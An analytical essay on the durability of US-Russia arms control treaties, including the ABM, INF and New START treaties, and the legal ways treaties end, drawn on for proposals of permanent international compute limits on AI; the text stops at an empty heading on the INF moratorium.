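# How long arms control treaties last, and what that implies for permanent limits on AI

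## Permanent AI limits and the ways a treaty can end

New START, the last treaty limiting the long-range nuclear arsenals of the United States and Russia, expired on 5 February 2026. Ten months later the two governments had not begun negotiating a successor, according to the Arms Control Association's *A New Start, or More False Promises on Nuclear Disarmament?* (2026).

Washington and Moscow signed a series of arms control treaties during and after the Cold War, and the best known have ended. The Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty, which restricted missile defences, lasted from 1972 to 2002. The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty, which banned a class of ground-launched missiles, lasted from 1988 to 2019. The Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), under which all but five of its members have promised not to acquire nuclear weapons, has been in force since 1970.

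This record matters to people who want similar agreements for advanced AI. Their main worry is superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds the best humans at nearly every intellectual task. They often propose a compute limit, which caps the computing power a developer may use to train an AI system. Such an agreement can set up a permanent regime, meaning rules and institutions meant to keep AI risk low with no planned end. Or it can buy time until an exit, the point at which the danger is over and nobody needs the rules any more.

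The two aims require a treaty to last for very different lengths of time. If an exit were twelve years away, an agreement that lasted fifteen years, as New START did, would last long enough, but it would fail as a permanent regime. Even a durable treaty is likely to lapse over a long enough period. If the chance of lapse (the end of the binding limits, by whatever route) stays at one per cent a year, the treaty has only about a 37 per cent chance of lasting a century.

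Some AI safety researchers argue that for AI to go well, the period of acute risk that very powerful AI opens must end at some point. In their view, whichever people, institutions or AI systems control the technology must then keep out actors who would use it to cause havoc, want a good and stable future themselves, and solve alignment, which means getting AI systems to pursue the goals that people intend. The arrangement must also last, without rivals overthrowing it or its own institutions decaying. Some capacity to recover from disasters would help too. To the extent that any of these conditions fails, the world is more likely to face perpetual risk.

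The argument is a reason not to treat alignment research as the whole problem, since alignment meets only one of the conditions. It also makes an exit less reassuring, because stability would still be needed after someone had built a safe superintelligence. The line between an exit and a permanent regime is therefore less clear than the definitions suggest. The main difference is that a negotiated permanent regime depends on rival governments choosing restraint year after year, while each remains able to abandon it. An exit would have to remove that dependence.

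Critics object that none of this is specific to AI. If technology keeps making irreversible destruction easier, the world has a general governance problem, and dealing with AI only leaves an unknown amount of time before the next hazard. Defenders answer that many of the useful tools are specific to AI, such as model audits and influence over hardware supply chains. That's a fair point, but someone still has to show that such controls can last.

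### How treaties begin and end

A treaty's limits take effect when it enters into force, not when it is signed. Each state must normally ratify it first, which in the United States requires the consent of two thirds of the Senate, and the treaty then enters into force on the date or in the manner that its text lays down. The American and Russian presidents signed New START in April 2010, the Senate consented by 71 votes to 26 that December, the Russian parliament approved it in late January, and it entered into force on 5 February 2011, ten months after signing (Congressional Research Service, *The New START Treaty*, 2020). Governments adopted the Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty, which would outlaw all nuclear test explosions, in 1996, but it has still not entered into force.

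Negotiators also decide how long the treaty will run. A treaty expires when it ends on a date fixed in its own text. New START had a ten-year term and allowed one extension. The parties used that extension in 2021, so by 2026 they could not extend the treaty again (Hansler and Atwood, 2026, *Fears of nuclear arms race rise as US-Russia treaty expires*). The NPT began with a twenty-five-year term, and its members made it indefinite in 1995. Finite terms are common in treaties generally. In a random sample of 146 agreements, the political scientist Barbara Koremenos found that two thirds had a finite duration (cited in Helfer, 2012, *Terminating Treaties*).

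Withdrawal is one party's lawful departure from a treaty after giving the notice that the text requires. A multilateral treaty normally continues for the remaining parties, but a bilateral treaty ends when either party leaves. Helfer found that states had withdrawn from only 191 (3.5 per cent) of the 5,416 multilateral agreements registered with the United Nations between 1945 and 2004. That low rate is reassuring about treaties in general, but it is weak evidence about agreements between two rivals.

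Parties can also replace one treaty with another. The 2002 Moscow Treaty on strategic warheads was due to end on 31 December 2012, but New START superseded it in 2011, according to the Nuclear Threat Initiative's *Treaty Between the United States of America and the Russian Federation*. Because new limits replaced the old ones, the Moscow Treaty's early end should not count as a failure of arms control.

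The *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties*, which governments adopted in 1969, sets general rules for ending or leaving a treaty. Under Article 54, a treaty may end, or a party may leave, as the treaty's text provides, or at any time if all the parties agree. Article 56 covers treaties with no provision on ending or leaving. A party may withdraw from such a treaty only if the parties intended to allow it or the nature of the treaty implies that right, and it must give at least twelve months' notice.

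That default can keep a state in a treaty it wants to leave. In 1997 North Korea tried to withdraw from the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, a human rights treaty with no withdrawal clause. The UN Human Rights Committee and the Secretary-General both rejected the attempt, and Helfer reports that North Korea later submitted an overdue report to the Committee and took part in the examination of that report. It is less clear whether the same default would hold a party to an arms treaty. Humphrey Waldock, who drafted rules on the subject for the UN's International Law Commission in 1963, listed disarmament treaties among those that should continue indefinitely. The drafters disagreed about his list and settled on the vaguer wording about intentions and the nature of the treaty.

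Article 62 allows a state to invoke a fundamental change of circumstances, but only under strict conditions. The parties must not have foreseen the change. The old circumstances must have been an essential basis of their consent, and the change must radically transform what they still have to do under the treaty. A state cannot rely on a change that its own breach caused. For an AI agreement, the foresight requirement might be the hardest to meet, because a government that signed a compute limit expecting training methods to improve could hardly claim that it had not foreseen the improvement.

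A treaty can also end through breach, under Article 60. If one party to a bilateral treaty violates a provision essential to the treaty's purpose, the other may terminate or suspend it. Terminating a multilateral treaty requires the unanimous agreement of the other parties, but a single state may suspend the treaty for itself if the breach radically changes every party's position. Disarmament treaties are the obvious example, because one state's cheating can endanger all the states that complied. A cap on training dangerous AI would plausibly qualify too.

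Suspension leaves a treaty in force while a party stops performing some or all of its duties. The Vienna Convention permits it on several grounds, including the consent of all the parties, and requires them to avoid acts that would obstruct a return to the treaty. Russia suspended New START in February 2023, although the treaty had no provision for suspension, and Russian officials cited Article 62 of the Vienna Convention. An analysis on Lawfare, a site on law and national security, judged the suspension legally invalid. The United States responded by halting its own data exchanges and notifications. Russia had also suspended a treaty on conventional forces in Europe in 2007, and the United States did not recognise that suspension. Chatham House's *Nuclear stability for all put at risk by Putin's speech* (2023) notes that this made no material difference to Russia's actions. It adds that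 Russia is a party to the Vienna Convention, whereas the United States signed it in 1970 but has never ratified it.

### Why "unlimited duration" is not permanent

Article XV of the ABM Treaty, formally the *Treaty on the Limitation of Anti-Ballistic Missile Systems*, begins "This Treaty shall be of unlimited duration." The next paragraph lets each party withdraw if it decides that "extraordinary events" related to the treaty's subject have jeopardized its "supreme interests". The departing party must give six months' notice and identify those events.

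This is the supreme-interests clause, and many arms control treaties contain a version of it. Nielsen and Simpson (2004) trace the NPT's withdrawal article to the Partial Test Ban Treaty of 1963. New START had a version that required three months' notice. The Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty also has one, but no state can use it until the treaty enters into force, as Koplow (2023) points out in *Russia, the CTBT, and International Law*.

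Most withdrawal clauses in other fields do not require a state to justify leaving. Arms control treaties often do, but Helfer notes that they generally let the departing state decide for itself whether the condition has been met. The NPT also requires the state to notify the UN Security Council. This might have provided an outside check, but the Council did nothing when North Korea announced its withdrawal in 2003, according to the Arms Control Association's *NPT Withdrawal*.

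"Unlimited duration" means that the text sets no end date. Because the ABM Treaty had a withdrawal clause, neither party could be legally sure that the other would stay bound for more than six months. The United States gave notice in December 2001, and the treaty ended the following June. Christol (2002), in *International Agreements of Unlimited Duration*, reviewed the American reasons and the criticism of them, and reported agreement that the United States had the legal right to give notice. Critics argued that leaving was unwise.

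The clause still has some value. The ABM Treaty contained it and lasted nearly thirty years. A state that gives notice remains bound until the notice period ends and stays responsible for any earlier breach. Helfer thinks this deters states from leaving and violating the rules the next day. Having to name extraordinary events may also make leaving politically harder. The Moscow Treaty was easier to leave, since its text, as printed by Outlook India, required only three months' written notice and no test of supreme interests.

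The drafters of an AI treaty could leave out the withdrawal clause, and there is precedent of a sort. Helfer cites a study by Koremenos and Allison Nau of 142 randomly sampled agreements, in which more than half of the security agreements had no withdrawal clause. The default rule in Article 56 would then make it harder for a state to withdraw lawfully. But Helfer argues more broadly that withdrawal clauses help states manage the risks of cooperating, which suggests that states would be less willing to join a treaty without one. Governments that cannot predict where a technology is heading have good reason to refuse a treaty they can never leave, and AI is surely harder to predict than missile defence was in 1972. Even without the clause, a government could still allege a breach, claim a fundamental change of circumstances, or stop complying.

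### What has to last

How long a treaty lasted can mean how long its legal text remained in force, how long the parties complied with it, or how long the restraint it was meant to secure persisted, with the dangerous weapons left unbuilt or unused. These periods often differ in length.

New START was in force for fifteen years, but the parties' system for checking each other's compliance broke down much sooner. On-site inspections stopped in 2020 because of the pandemic and never resumed, as The Independent's *The last US-Russia nuclear pact expires* recounts, and Russia stopped the required data exchanges in 2023. Both governments nonetheless said they were still observing the numerical limits, according to Fox News' *No limits, no inspections* (2026). A Peace Research Institute Oslo commentary, *Lamentations for the New START Treaty are immaterial*, treats the 2023 suspension as confirmation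 that the treaty was already irrelevant. That seems too strong if the limits held, though without inspections each side had to rely much more on its own satellites and intelligence to check.

Some restraint may also outlast a treaty's text. The Arms Control Association's *The End of New START and What's Next?* (2026) reports that a week after New START expired, Russia's foreign minister, Sergey Lavrov, said Russia would respect the old limits for as long as the United States did, though nothing binds Russia to that promise. Limited production capacity is a firmer restraint. In The Independent's *Why the end of the New START treaty doesn't necessarily mean another nuclear arms race*, the nuclear analyst Ankit Panda notes that the United States cannot yet meet its target of making 30 plutonium pits, the cores of nuclear warheads, and hopes to do so by 2028. At the height of the Cold War it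 made around 2,000.

Nuclear testing is the opposite case, in which restraint has lasted without a binding treaty. The United States has carried out no explosive nuclear test since 1992, even though the Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty has never entered into force. But without a treaty in force, accusations of secret testing are harder to check. In February 2026 American officials accused China of a secret test in June 2020. The test ban organisation's monitoring network had recorded two very small seismic events on the day of the alleged test, but the organisation's head said the data alone could not establish their cause. The treaty provides for on-site inspections that could help resolve such a dispute, but no country can request one until the treaty is in force.

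A compute limit does not protect anyone from what a leading AI state builds once that state has left the treaty or begun to cheat, even if the treaty is still in force. Treaty dates are therefore an imperfect guide to how long restraint on AI would last, because they show only how long the text was in force. New START's verification system stopped working three to six years before the treaty lapsed, while the restraint may outlast the treaty by a period not yet known.

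## The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, 1972 to 2002

The ABM Treaty limited defences against long-range nuclear missiles. By the late 1960s the United States and the Soviet Union could each destroy the other with these missiles, and both were working on interceptors to shoot them down in flight. If one country could protect itself, its rival would no longer be sure of being able to retaliate after an attack. The obvious response would be to build more missiles than the defence could stop. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty Demarcation and Succession Agreements*, many analysts and officials believed that neither side would limit its offensive forces while the other deployed widespread defences. The two governments therefore agreed to stay vulnerable to each other and, under an interim agreement made at the same time, froze their numbers of offensive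 missile launchers.

Not everyone accepts that this restrained the arms race. The National Institute for Public Policy (2021), an American think tank that favours missile defence, quotes a senior Soviet military official who thought the treaty had allowed the Soviet Union a considerably larger offensive arsenal than it would otherwise have had. It also quotes an analyst who argues that the treaty spared Moscow an expensive contest in a field where the Americans led, which freed money for offensive missiles. Soviet offensive forces did grow after 1972, which gives the objection some support. But the objection depends on Moscow responding to American defences mainly with defences of its own, when it might have built even more missiles to get through them.

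### What the treaty limited

The treaty allowed each country two defended areas, one around its capital and one around a field of missile silos. The areas had to be at least 1,300 kilometres apart, so that they could not grow into a national shield, and each could hold no more than 100 interceptors. A 1974 protocol cut the allowance to one area each. The Soviet Union kept its defences around Moscow. The United States chose its missile fields near Grand Forks, North Dakota, but that system ran only briefly and has been inactive since 1976, according to the government fact sheet *The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty* (Federation of American Scientists, 1994). The United States therefore did not use its allowance for most of the treaty's life.

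Interceptors need powerful radars to guide them, so the treaty limited radars too. Any new early-warning radar had to be on the edge of the country's territory and face outward, so that it could warn of an attack but would be of little use for defending the interior. The parties also promised not to give anti-aircraft missiles the ability to stop long-range ballistic missiles. Each side verified the other's compliance with its own satellites and other technical means, and either could raise doubts in a joint body, the Standing Consultative Commission.

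The drafters also tried to cover weapons that nobody had yet built. Article V banned the development, testing and deployment of missile defences based at sea, in the air, in space or on mobile launchers on land. A separate text, Agreed Statement D, dealt with future systems based on "other physical principles", such as lasers. If either country created one, the two countries would discuss specific limits and agree on them through the treaty's amendment procedure. The statement appears in the Federation of American Scientists' *Agreed Statements, Common Understandings, and Unilateral Statements Regarding the Treaty* (1972).

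On 9 May 1972, before the two governments signed the treaty, the head of the American delegation, Gerard Smith, said that a failure to agree on fuller limits on offensive weapons within five years could jeopardize American supreme interests and would be a basis for withdrawal under the treaty's supreme-interests clause. The two governments reached no such agreement in that time, but the United States stayed in the treaty. At the first review, in 1977, both governments agreed that the treaty had worked well and needed no amendment, according to the official American narrative printed with the Federation of American Scientists' *Treaty Between the United States of America and the Union of Soviet Socialist Republics*.

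### The radar at Krasnoyarsk

In 1983 the United States discovered that the Soviet Union was building a large early-warning radar near Krasnoyarsk, deep inside Siberia. The arms control historian Michael Krepon explains the choice of site in *Krasnoyarsk* (Arms Control Wonk, 2019), drawing on a book by two former Soviet experts. Soviet planners wanted to cover the approaches from the northeast. The treaty permitted sites such as Norilsk, but these had brutal weather and no infrastructure to support construction. The defence minister and the General Staff preferred the cheaper inland site, and the government claimed that the radar was for tracking objects in space.

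Soviet officials knew the claim would not hold up. In an internal note from December 1986, published by George Washington University, the official Vitaly Katayev conceded that the radar contradicted Article VI of the treaty because it faced inward. By 1988 the U.S. government was saying that new nuclear arms agreements would be "impossible" until the radar came down. The Los Angeles Times' *Soviet Radar Imperils ABM Pact, U.S. Says* reported that the government was also considering declaring a material breach, which would have given it legal grounds to end the treaty.

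Moscow first tried to get something in return. The Foreign Ministry's chief arms control expert offered to dismantle the radar if the United States would observe the treaty for another nine or ten years, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Kremlin Offers to Dismantle Radar Facility*. An internal Soviet paper, also published by George Washington University, had suggested as a last resort that both countries give up their right to withdraw for ten years. The Soviet Union was trying to make the treaty harder to leave even while violating it, because it wanted limits on American defences far more than it wanted this radar.

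The United States held out, and in September 1989 the Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev, told President George H. W. Bush that the Soviet Union would dismantle the radar without conditions. In October, his foreign minister publicly admitted that the radar was a clear violation of the treaty. Demolition began in May 1990, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Big Radar Station Being Dismantled* (1990).

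The episode is encouraging about verification, although a radar thirty storeys high is easy to find. Enforcement was less encouraging, because the Soviet Union took about seven years to correct the violation and did so when Gorbachev wanted a treaty on offensive weapons that Washington would not sign while the radar stood. The delay was tolerable partly because the radar had limited military value. Krepon notes that an attacker could quickly destroy such installations in a war.

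### The broad interpretation

In March 1983 President Ronald Reagan announced the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI), a research programme on missile defences, including space-based ones. Article V appeared to ban the development and testing of space-based systems outside a laboratory. In October 1985 the administration said that it had re-examined the treaty and concluded that it allowed more of this work.

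The dispute was over how Article V related to Agreed Statement D. Article II defined a missile defence system as one "currently consisting of" interceptors, launchers and radars. On the broad interpretation, Article V covered only those 1972 technologies, and lasers and other exotic systems fell under Agreed Statement D alone. Under that statement, limits were to be agreed once such systems had been created, so a country could develop and test them until then, even in space. On the narrow interpretation, the word "currently" showed that the three components were only examples, so Article V covered space-based systems of every kind, and the statement applied to exotic systems at fixed sites on land. The Heritage Foundation's *Weighing the Evidence*, which argued for the broad interpretation, pointed out that both interpretations allowed tests of new technology at fixed land sites.

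Critics found the new reading hard to take seriously. Irish's *SDI and the ABM Treaty* quotes the columnist Anthony Lewis as saying it "ought to embarrass the most brazen lawyer in town". But the administration's reply had some substance. Reagan's directive of 11 October 1985, *The ABM Treaty and the SDI Program*, argued that the strict reading reflected what American negotiators had hoped to achieve, and that the Soviet side had resisted it during the talks. If that was right, the United States had been holding itself to a ban that the Soviet Union had never accepted.

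In the same directive, Reagan called the broader reading "fully justified" but declined to use it, deciding that SDI could continue within the strict limits. Politics was a large part of the reason. Nitze, his senior arms control adviser, urged him to assure Congress and the allies that SDI would not expand, because the programme needed their support. Congress later refused to fund tests that the narrow interpretation prohibited. The Clinton administration formally returned to the narrow interpretation in 1993.

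So the ban survived its first serious challenge, but only because Congress and the allies backed it. The wording alone would not have settled the dispute, because the drafters had defined what was banned partly by listing the components of the time. An AI agreement that defined dangerous training by current methods would be open to the same kind of argument.

The executive branch had meanwhile stopped believing in the treaty's premise. In 1988 Washington told its delegation to the treaty's five-yearly review to reject any language that presented mutual vulnerability as a workable long-term solution (State Department, *Foreign Relations of the United States, 1981–1988, Volume XLIV, Part 1*).

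### A missing partner and a blurred line

The Soviet Union dissolved in December 1991, which left it unclear who the other party to the treaty was. Some American critics hoped that the treaty would lapse because it no longer had a second party. Russia was the natural successor, but several Soviet early-warning radars were now in other countries, including two in Ukraine, and the interceptor test range was in Kazakhstan. The Clinton administration wanted to keep the treaty and negotiated a memorandum that named Russia, Ukraine, Belarus and Kazakhstan as joint successors and allowed them one defended area between them.

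During the Gulf War of 1991, Iraq fired short-range Scud missiles at Israel and Saudi Arabia, and American Patriot batteries had limited success against them. The United States wanted better theatre defences, meaning defences against shorter-range missiles aimed at troops or allies. The treaty allowed these but forbade giving them the ability to stop long-range missiles, and it did not define precisely what counted as that ability. A good enough theatre interceptor might have it without anyone intending it to. Russia feared that the United States would use such interceptors against Russian missiles.

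The agreements of September 1997 classified interceptors mainly by how each side tested them. An interceptor with a speed below 3 kilometres per second counted as a theatre weapon if no test used a target faster than 5 kilometres per second or with a range above 3,500 kilometres. Faster interceptors had to meet the same test limits, and neither country could base them in space. But each country would decide for itself whether its faster interceptors complied with the treaty, so the rules were vaguest for the interceptors that worried Russia most.

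These agreements never took effect. Clinton planned to send them to the Senate once the Russian parliament had approved START II, a 1993 treaty on deeper cuts in offensive weapons. The parliament did not do so until April 2000. By then many members of Congress regarded the ABM Treaty as outdated, and some objected that the new agreements would only prolong it.

The *National Missile Defense Act of 1999* (U.S. Congress, 1999) made it national policy to deploy a defence of American territory against "limited ballistic missile attack" as soon as technology allowed. Clinton signed it but said in his signing statement that the law left the decision on deployment open (American Presidency Project, 1999). The Arms Control Association (1999) reported that he would base the decision on the state of the technology, the missile threat, the cost and the effect on arms control. His administration tried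 to negotiate treaty amendments that would allow a limited national defence, but Russia refused. Clinton left office without ordering deployment.

### The American withdrawal

George W. Bush argued for moving beyond the treaty on 1 May 2001, less than four months after taking office (Rusten, 2010, *U.S. Withdrawal from the Antiballistic Missile Treaty*). The attacks of 11 September therefore strengthened an existing policy. The administration first proposed that the United States and Russia set the treaty aside together, but Russia declined (Congressional Research Service, 2002). On 13 December 2001 the United States gave notice of withdrawal to Russia, Ukraine, Belarus and Kazakhstan.

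In the diplomatic note, which the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Withdrawal From the ABM Treaty* reprints, the United States said that the Soviet Union no longer existed and that relations with Russia had become cooperative. It did not accuse Russia of breaking the treaty. The extraordinary events it cited were that since 1972 various states and groups had acquired or sought weapons of mass destruction, that some were prepared to use them against the United States, and that a number of states were developing long-range missiles. These trends had built up over many years, but the supreme-interests clause was loose enough to cover them.

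Supporters of withdrawal argued that the treaty regulated a rivalry that had ended. It prevented the United States from defending itself against North Korea and Iran, they said, while doing nothing to stop those countries from building missiles. They also argued that a small defence would not threaten Russia, which had thousands of warheads. Russian leaders largely agreed with this last point. In *Russian President Vladimir Putin's response to the U.S. decision to withdraw*, Putin (2001) called the decision a mistake but said it did not threaten his country's security. Bellona (2002), a Norwegian environmental group, reported that his defence minister, Sergei Ivanov, said Russia had no need to retaliate because the American system existed "in virtual space".

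Opponents of withdrawal could also argue that if the defences barely existed, there was little reason to hurry out of a treaty that still reassured Russia. Supporters could reasonably answer that the treaty banned many of the tests needed to find out what would work. The harder objection was that Russian planners had to consider what a small system might become over several decades. Without the treaty, nothing would bind the United States to keep the system small, and no one in 2001 could promise that it would stay that way.

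### After the treaty

The treaty ended on 13 June 2002 with very little protest. The next day Russia declared that it was no longer bound by START II. The Russian parliament's ratification law of April 2000 had listed American withdrawal from the ABM Treaty among the grounds for leaving START II, according to Russian Life's *U.S. Withdrawal from the ABM Treaty* (2000). Boese (2002), in *Russia Declares Itself No Longer Bound by START II*, judged the declaration more symbolic than substantive, because START II had never entered into force and was unlikely to. Still, START II would have banned land-based missiles with several warheads each, and Russia was now free to keep them.

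Three weeks before the ABM Treaty ended, Bush and Putin signed the Moscow Treaty, which committed both countries to fewer deployed warheads. No immediate race in numbers followed. The old argument for expecting one depended on two rivals with the money and the will to compete, and in 2002 Russia had little money and the United States was cutting its arsenal anyway.

The effects that did appear came later. When Russia signed New START in 2010, it attached a statement that the treaty could remain viable only if the United States did not build up its missile defences. The United States would not accept a legal limit on them, since the Senate would have rejected it. Russia never withdrew on that ground, just as the United States had not acted on its own five-year warning in the 1970s. A state's declared reason for leaving a treaty seems to be a poor guide to when it will leave.

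In March 2018 Putin presented a set of new delivery systems, including a hypersonic glide vehicle that manoeuvres on its way to the target, a nuclear-powered cruise missile and a nuclear-powered torpedo. He described them as Russia's answer to the American withdrawal and the defences that followed. He may have overstated the link, because Russia had an ageing arsenal and other reasons to modernise it. But the weapons fit a version of the reasoning behind the 1972 treaty, in which a country that fears a defence looks for ways around it as well as building more missiles.

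American plans have also grown. The system that began operating in 2004 had five interceptors in Alaska, and its stated purpose was to stop a small attack. In January 2025 President Donald Trump ordered a shield, later named Golden Dome, against attacks by major powers as well as smaller adversaries. The plan includes interceptors in space, which Article V would have banned. The programme was still in development in 2026 and may never work as intended, but the plan suggests that Russia's long-term worry was more reasonable than it looked in 2001.

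### How the ban on future technology fared

More than eighteen years passed between Reagan's SDI speech and the notice of withdrawal, a long time for a treaty to hold back a technology that a superpower's president wanted. There is evidence that it did so. Reagan's own directive said that staying within the strict interpretation had slowed the programme and made it more expensive. According to the State Department's *Minutes of a National Security Planning Group Meeting*, his defence secretary, Caspar Weinberger, complained that one test, first planned as an interception, had been "redesigned to miss". Atomic Archive's *Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty (1972)* notes that within days of the treaty's end, builders broke ground in Alaska on a missile defence test site that it had prohibited.

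The treaty should not get credit for all eighteen years. Space-based lasers were nowhere near ready in the 1980s, so the strict interpretation did not deprive the United States of a working defence. Leaving while the Soviet Union existed also risked a stronger response than Russia could manage in 2001. By the end of the 1990s the ban was harder to keep, because the technology looked more promising and the rival was weak.

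Before it withdrew, the United States reinterpreted the treaty's text, negotiated a clearer boundary, sought amendments and proposed a joint termination. Amendment might have saved part of the treaty, since Clinton wanted a limited national defence and Bush said he did too. Russia understandably refused to amend it, so in 2001 the United States had to choose between keeping the whole treaty and leaving it.

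Agreed Statement D did not help with any of this, because it called for the parties to negotiate limits on exotic future systems. The defence that the United States wanted by 2001 used interceptor missiles and radars, the same basic components that the treaty had listed in 1972. The change was that the United States wanted them more. In the 1980s Congress had refused to fund tests outside the narrow interpretation, but in 1999 it voted to deploy a national defence as soon as possible, even though Article I still prohibited one.

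## The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty, 1988 to 2019

The INF Treaty banned American and Soviet ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres, whether they carried nuclear or conventional warheads. It covered ballistic missiles, which fly in an arc after their engines burn out, and cruise missiles, which fly like small pilotless aircraft.

The dispute behind the treaty began in the late 1970s, when the Soviet Union deployed the SS-20, a missile with three nuclear warheads and a range of about 4,000 kilometres. It could hit most NATO countries but not the United States, and NATO had no comparable missile in Western Europe that could reach Moscow. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Russian Compliance with the Intermediate Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty*, some allied leaders doubted that an American president would strike the Soviet Union on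 their behalf if doing so put American cities at risk. Moscow might therefore be able to intimidate Europe without fighting.

In December 1979 NATO decided to deploy 572 new American missiles in five European countries starting in 1983, and to offer talks on limiting such weapons. The deployment plan was very unpopular, and in October 1983 nearly three million people across Europe protested against it.

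### Why both sides gave up the whole class

In November 1981 President Reagan offered to cancel NATO's deployment if the Soviet Union scrapped all its intermediate-range missiles. The offer may not have been entirely serious. Perkovich's *No Losers* uses it as an example of hawkish officials appearing to pursue arms control so that Congress would pay for new weapons. The Soviet Union walked out of the talks when the American missiles began to arrive in late 1983, and returned in March 1985.

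Gorbachev then moved towards the American position. In October 1986 he offered to remove these missiles from Europe while keeping 33 SS-20s in Asia. By June 1987 he had accepted a worldwide ban that also covered shorter-range missiles. He and Reagan signed the treaty that December, and it entered into force on 1 June 1988.

The Soviet Union had to destroy more than twice as many missiles as the United States, but in return it removed a new threat to its territory. Both countries could still hit the targets these missiles had covered. The treaty did not restrict missiles on ships and aircraft, and Reagan's defence secretary, Frank Carlucci, told the Senate that both countries could aim their long-range missiles at the same places. Having these alternatives made the ban much easier to accept than one on a capability with no substitute. A complete ban was also simpler to check than a numerical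 limit, because a single prohibited missile would prove a violation.

### A permanent ban with temporary inspections

By May 1991 the Soviet Union had destroyed 1,846 missiles and the United States 846, a total of 2,692. Crews burned, crushed, blew up or cut apart the missiles while the other country's inspectors watched.

Earlier agreements between the two countries had relied almost entirely on satellites and other remote monitoring. The INF Treaty added short-notice visits to listed sites, starting at 20 a year and falling to 10. Each country could also keep inspectors permanently at the gates of one of the other's missile plants, at Votkinsk in Russia and Magna in Utah. The State Department's *Fact Sheet* (2001) counts 851 inspections by the United States and 540 by the Soviet Union and its successors.

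The treaty text, reproduced by the Reagan Library (1987), allowed inspections for only 13 years. They ended on schedule on 31 May 2001, although the ban itself had no end date. This timetable made sense for confirming that the old missiles were gone, but it was less suited to preventing new ones. American intelligence later concluded that Russia had secretly begun to develop a prohibited missile, probably by the mid-2000s.

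Even if inspections had continued, they might have missed the new missile. Inspectors could visit only listed sites, and the permanent monitoring covered plants for ballistic missiles, while the new weapon was a cruise missile. A permanent ban needed inspection rules that could change as the parties' factories and weapons changed, and a permanent limit on AI training would also need rules that could adapt.

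### The dispute over the 9M729

The Russian missile was the 9M729. The treaty allowed a country to test missiles meant for ships or aircraft from land if it used a fixed launcher built only for testing. According to Daniel Coats, the American director of national intelligence, Russia first tested the 9M729 from a fixed launcher to a range well beyond 500 kilometres, then from a mobile launcher to a range of less than 500 kilometres. Either test could look lawful by itself, but together they gave Russia a mobile ground-launched missile with a prohibited range.

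Russia began the tests in 2008, but the Obama administration did not brief Congress on its concerns until late 2011. It raised them with Russia in May 2013 and publicly declared a violation in July 2014. Some members of Congress suspected that officials had kept quiet to protect New START, which the Senate approved in 2010. Officials replied that it had taken several tests to establish that the missile was ground-launched. That is plausible given how Russia tested the missile, but it does not explain why the administration waited more than a year after briefing Congress to confront Russia.

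Russia denied any violation and complained that the United States had offered no details. Washington said it had given Russia enough information to identify the missile, including the test coordinates and the names of the companies involved, but it did not publicly name the 9M729 until late 2017. Russia then acknowledged that the missile existed and said that its longest flight had covered less than 480 kilometres. The treaty defined a cruise missile's range as how far it could fly before running out of fuel, so Russia's claim, even if true, would not have shown that the missile complied.

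The treaty had its own forum for such disputes, the Special Verification Commission, which had to meet if either party asked. It had met 26 times by 2001, and much of its work had concerned inspection procedures. The United States convened it in November 2016, for the first time in 16 years, and again in December 2017. Neither meeting resolved the dispute. The commission had no independent judges and no power to impose a finding. The United States also turned to it late, since Russia appears to have deployed the missile in December 2016, weeks after the November meeting.

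### Russia's counter-charges

Russia in turn accused the United States of three violations. Two of the accusations were that target rockets used in missile defence tests were intermediate-range missiles, and that armed drones met the treaty's definition of a cruise missile. The American replies were fairly strong. The treaty allowed certain rockets for research, and the targets had never carried weapons. Drones returned to base after an attack, while the treaty covered missiles that were destroyed in the attack.

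The third charge concerned missile defence sites in Romania and Poland. These sites were designed to use a version of the Mk-41, a launcher that US Navy ships use to fire Tomahawk cruise missiles. Russia argued that the launcher could fire Tomahawks from land too, which would make it prohibited. The United States answered that the land version lacked the necessary software and equipment, and that nobody had tested it with a ground-launched cruise missile.

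The United States had the better case on the treaty's wording. But the Congressional Research Service noted that the treaty did not require visible differences between the two versions, so Russia had no easy way to check the American assurance. Russia's worry about the launcher family was also plausible. The US Army's later Typhon system uses a variant of the Mk-41 and can fire Tomahawks from land, though that doesn't show that the Romanian site could.

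In January 2019 Russia offered to display the 9M729 if the United States would demonstrate the limits of its launchers in Romania. Washington refused, because looking at a parked missile would not show how far it could fly, and insisted that Russia destroy the missiles, their launchers and the supporting equipment. An exchange of visits might have eased the argument over the launchers in Romania, but it could not have settled the larger dispute over the missile's range.

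### China outside the treaty

The treaty bound only the United States and the Soviet Union, and later the Soviet successor states. From the start, China could build any missile that the treaty prohibited, while the Soviet Union gave up 162 SS-20s that it had based east of the Urals to threaten China.

In 2007 Russia's defence minister, Sergei Ivanov, told his American counterpart, Robert Gates, that Russia wanted to leave the treaty so that it could deploy missiles against Iran, Pakistan and China. That year Russia also proposed at the United Nations that other countries join the ban. The United States supported the proposal, but no other country joined. China had little reason to, since it would have had to give up its ground-launched missiles while the United States kept similar weapons on ships and aircraft.

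Some Americans came to share Russia's complaint. In 2014 John Bolton, later President Trump's national security adviser, argued that the treaty restricted the United States in East Asia but not China. When Trump announced on 20 October 2018 that the United States would withdraw, he cited both Russia's violation and China's absence from the treaty.

The military case for leaving the treaty because of China was weaker than it sounded. The United States could already threaten Chinese targets from the sea and air, and ground-launched missiles would need an ally that was close enough to China and willing to host them. In November 2018, a group of senators proposed withholding money for new missiles until the administration named such an ally. Still, land-based launchers would have given American commanders more options, and the treaty did not bar China from having them.

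### The end of the treaty

On 4 December 2018 Secretary of State Mike Pompeo declared Russia in material breach and gave it 60 days to return to compliance. NATO's foreign ministers endorsed the finding the same day, after the United States had spent years persuading its allies. Two months earlier NATO's secretary general had said only that a violation was "the most plausible assessment".

Russia did not give up the missile. On 2 February 2019 the United States suspended its obligations and gave six months' notice under the treaty's supreme-interests clause. Russia suspended its participation the same day, and the treaty ended on 2 August 2019.

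### The moratorium and the new missiles

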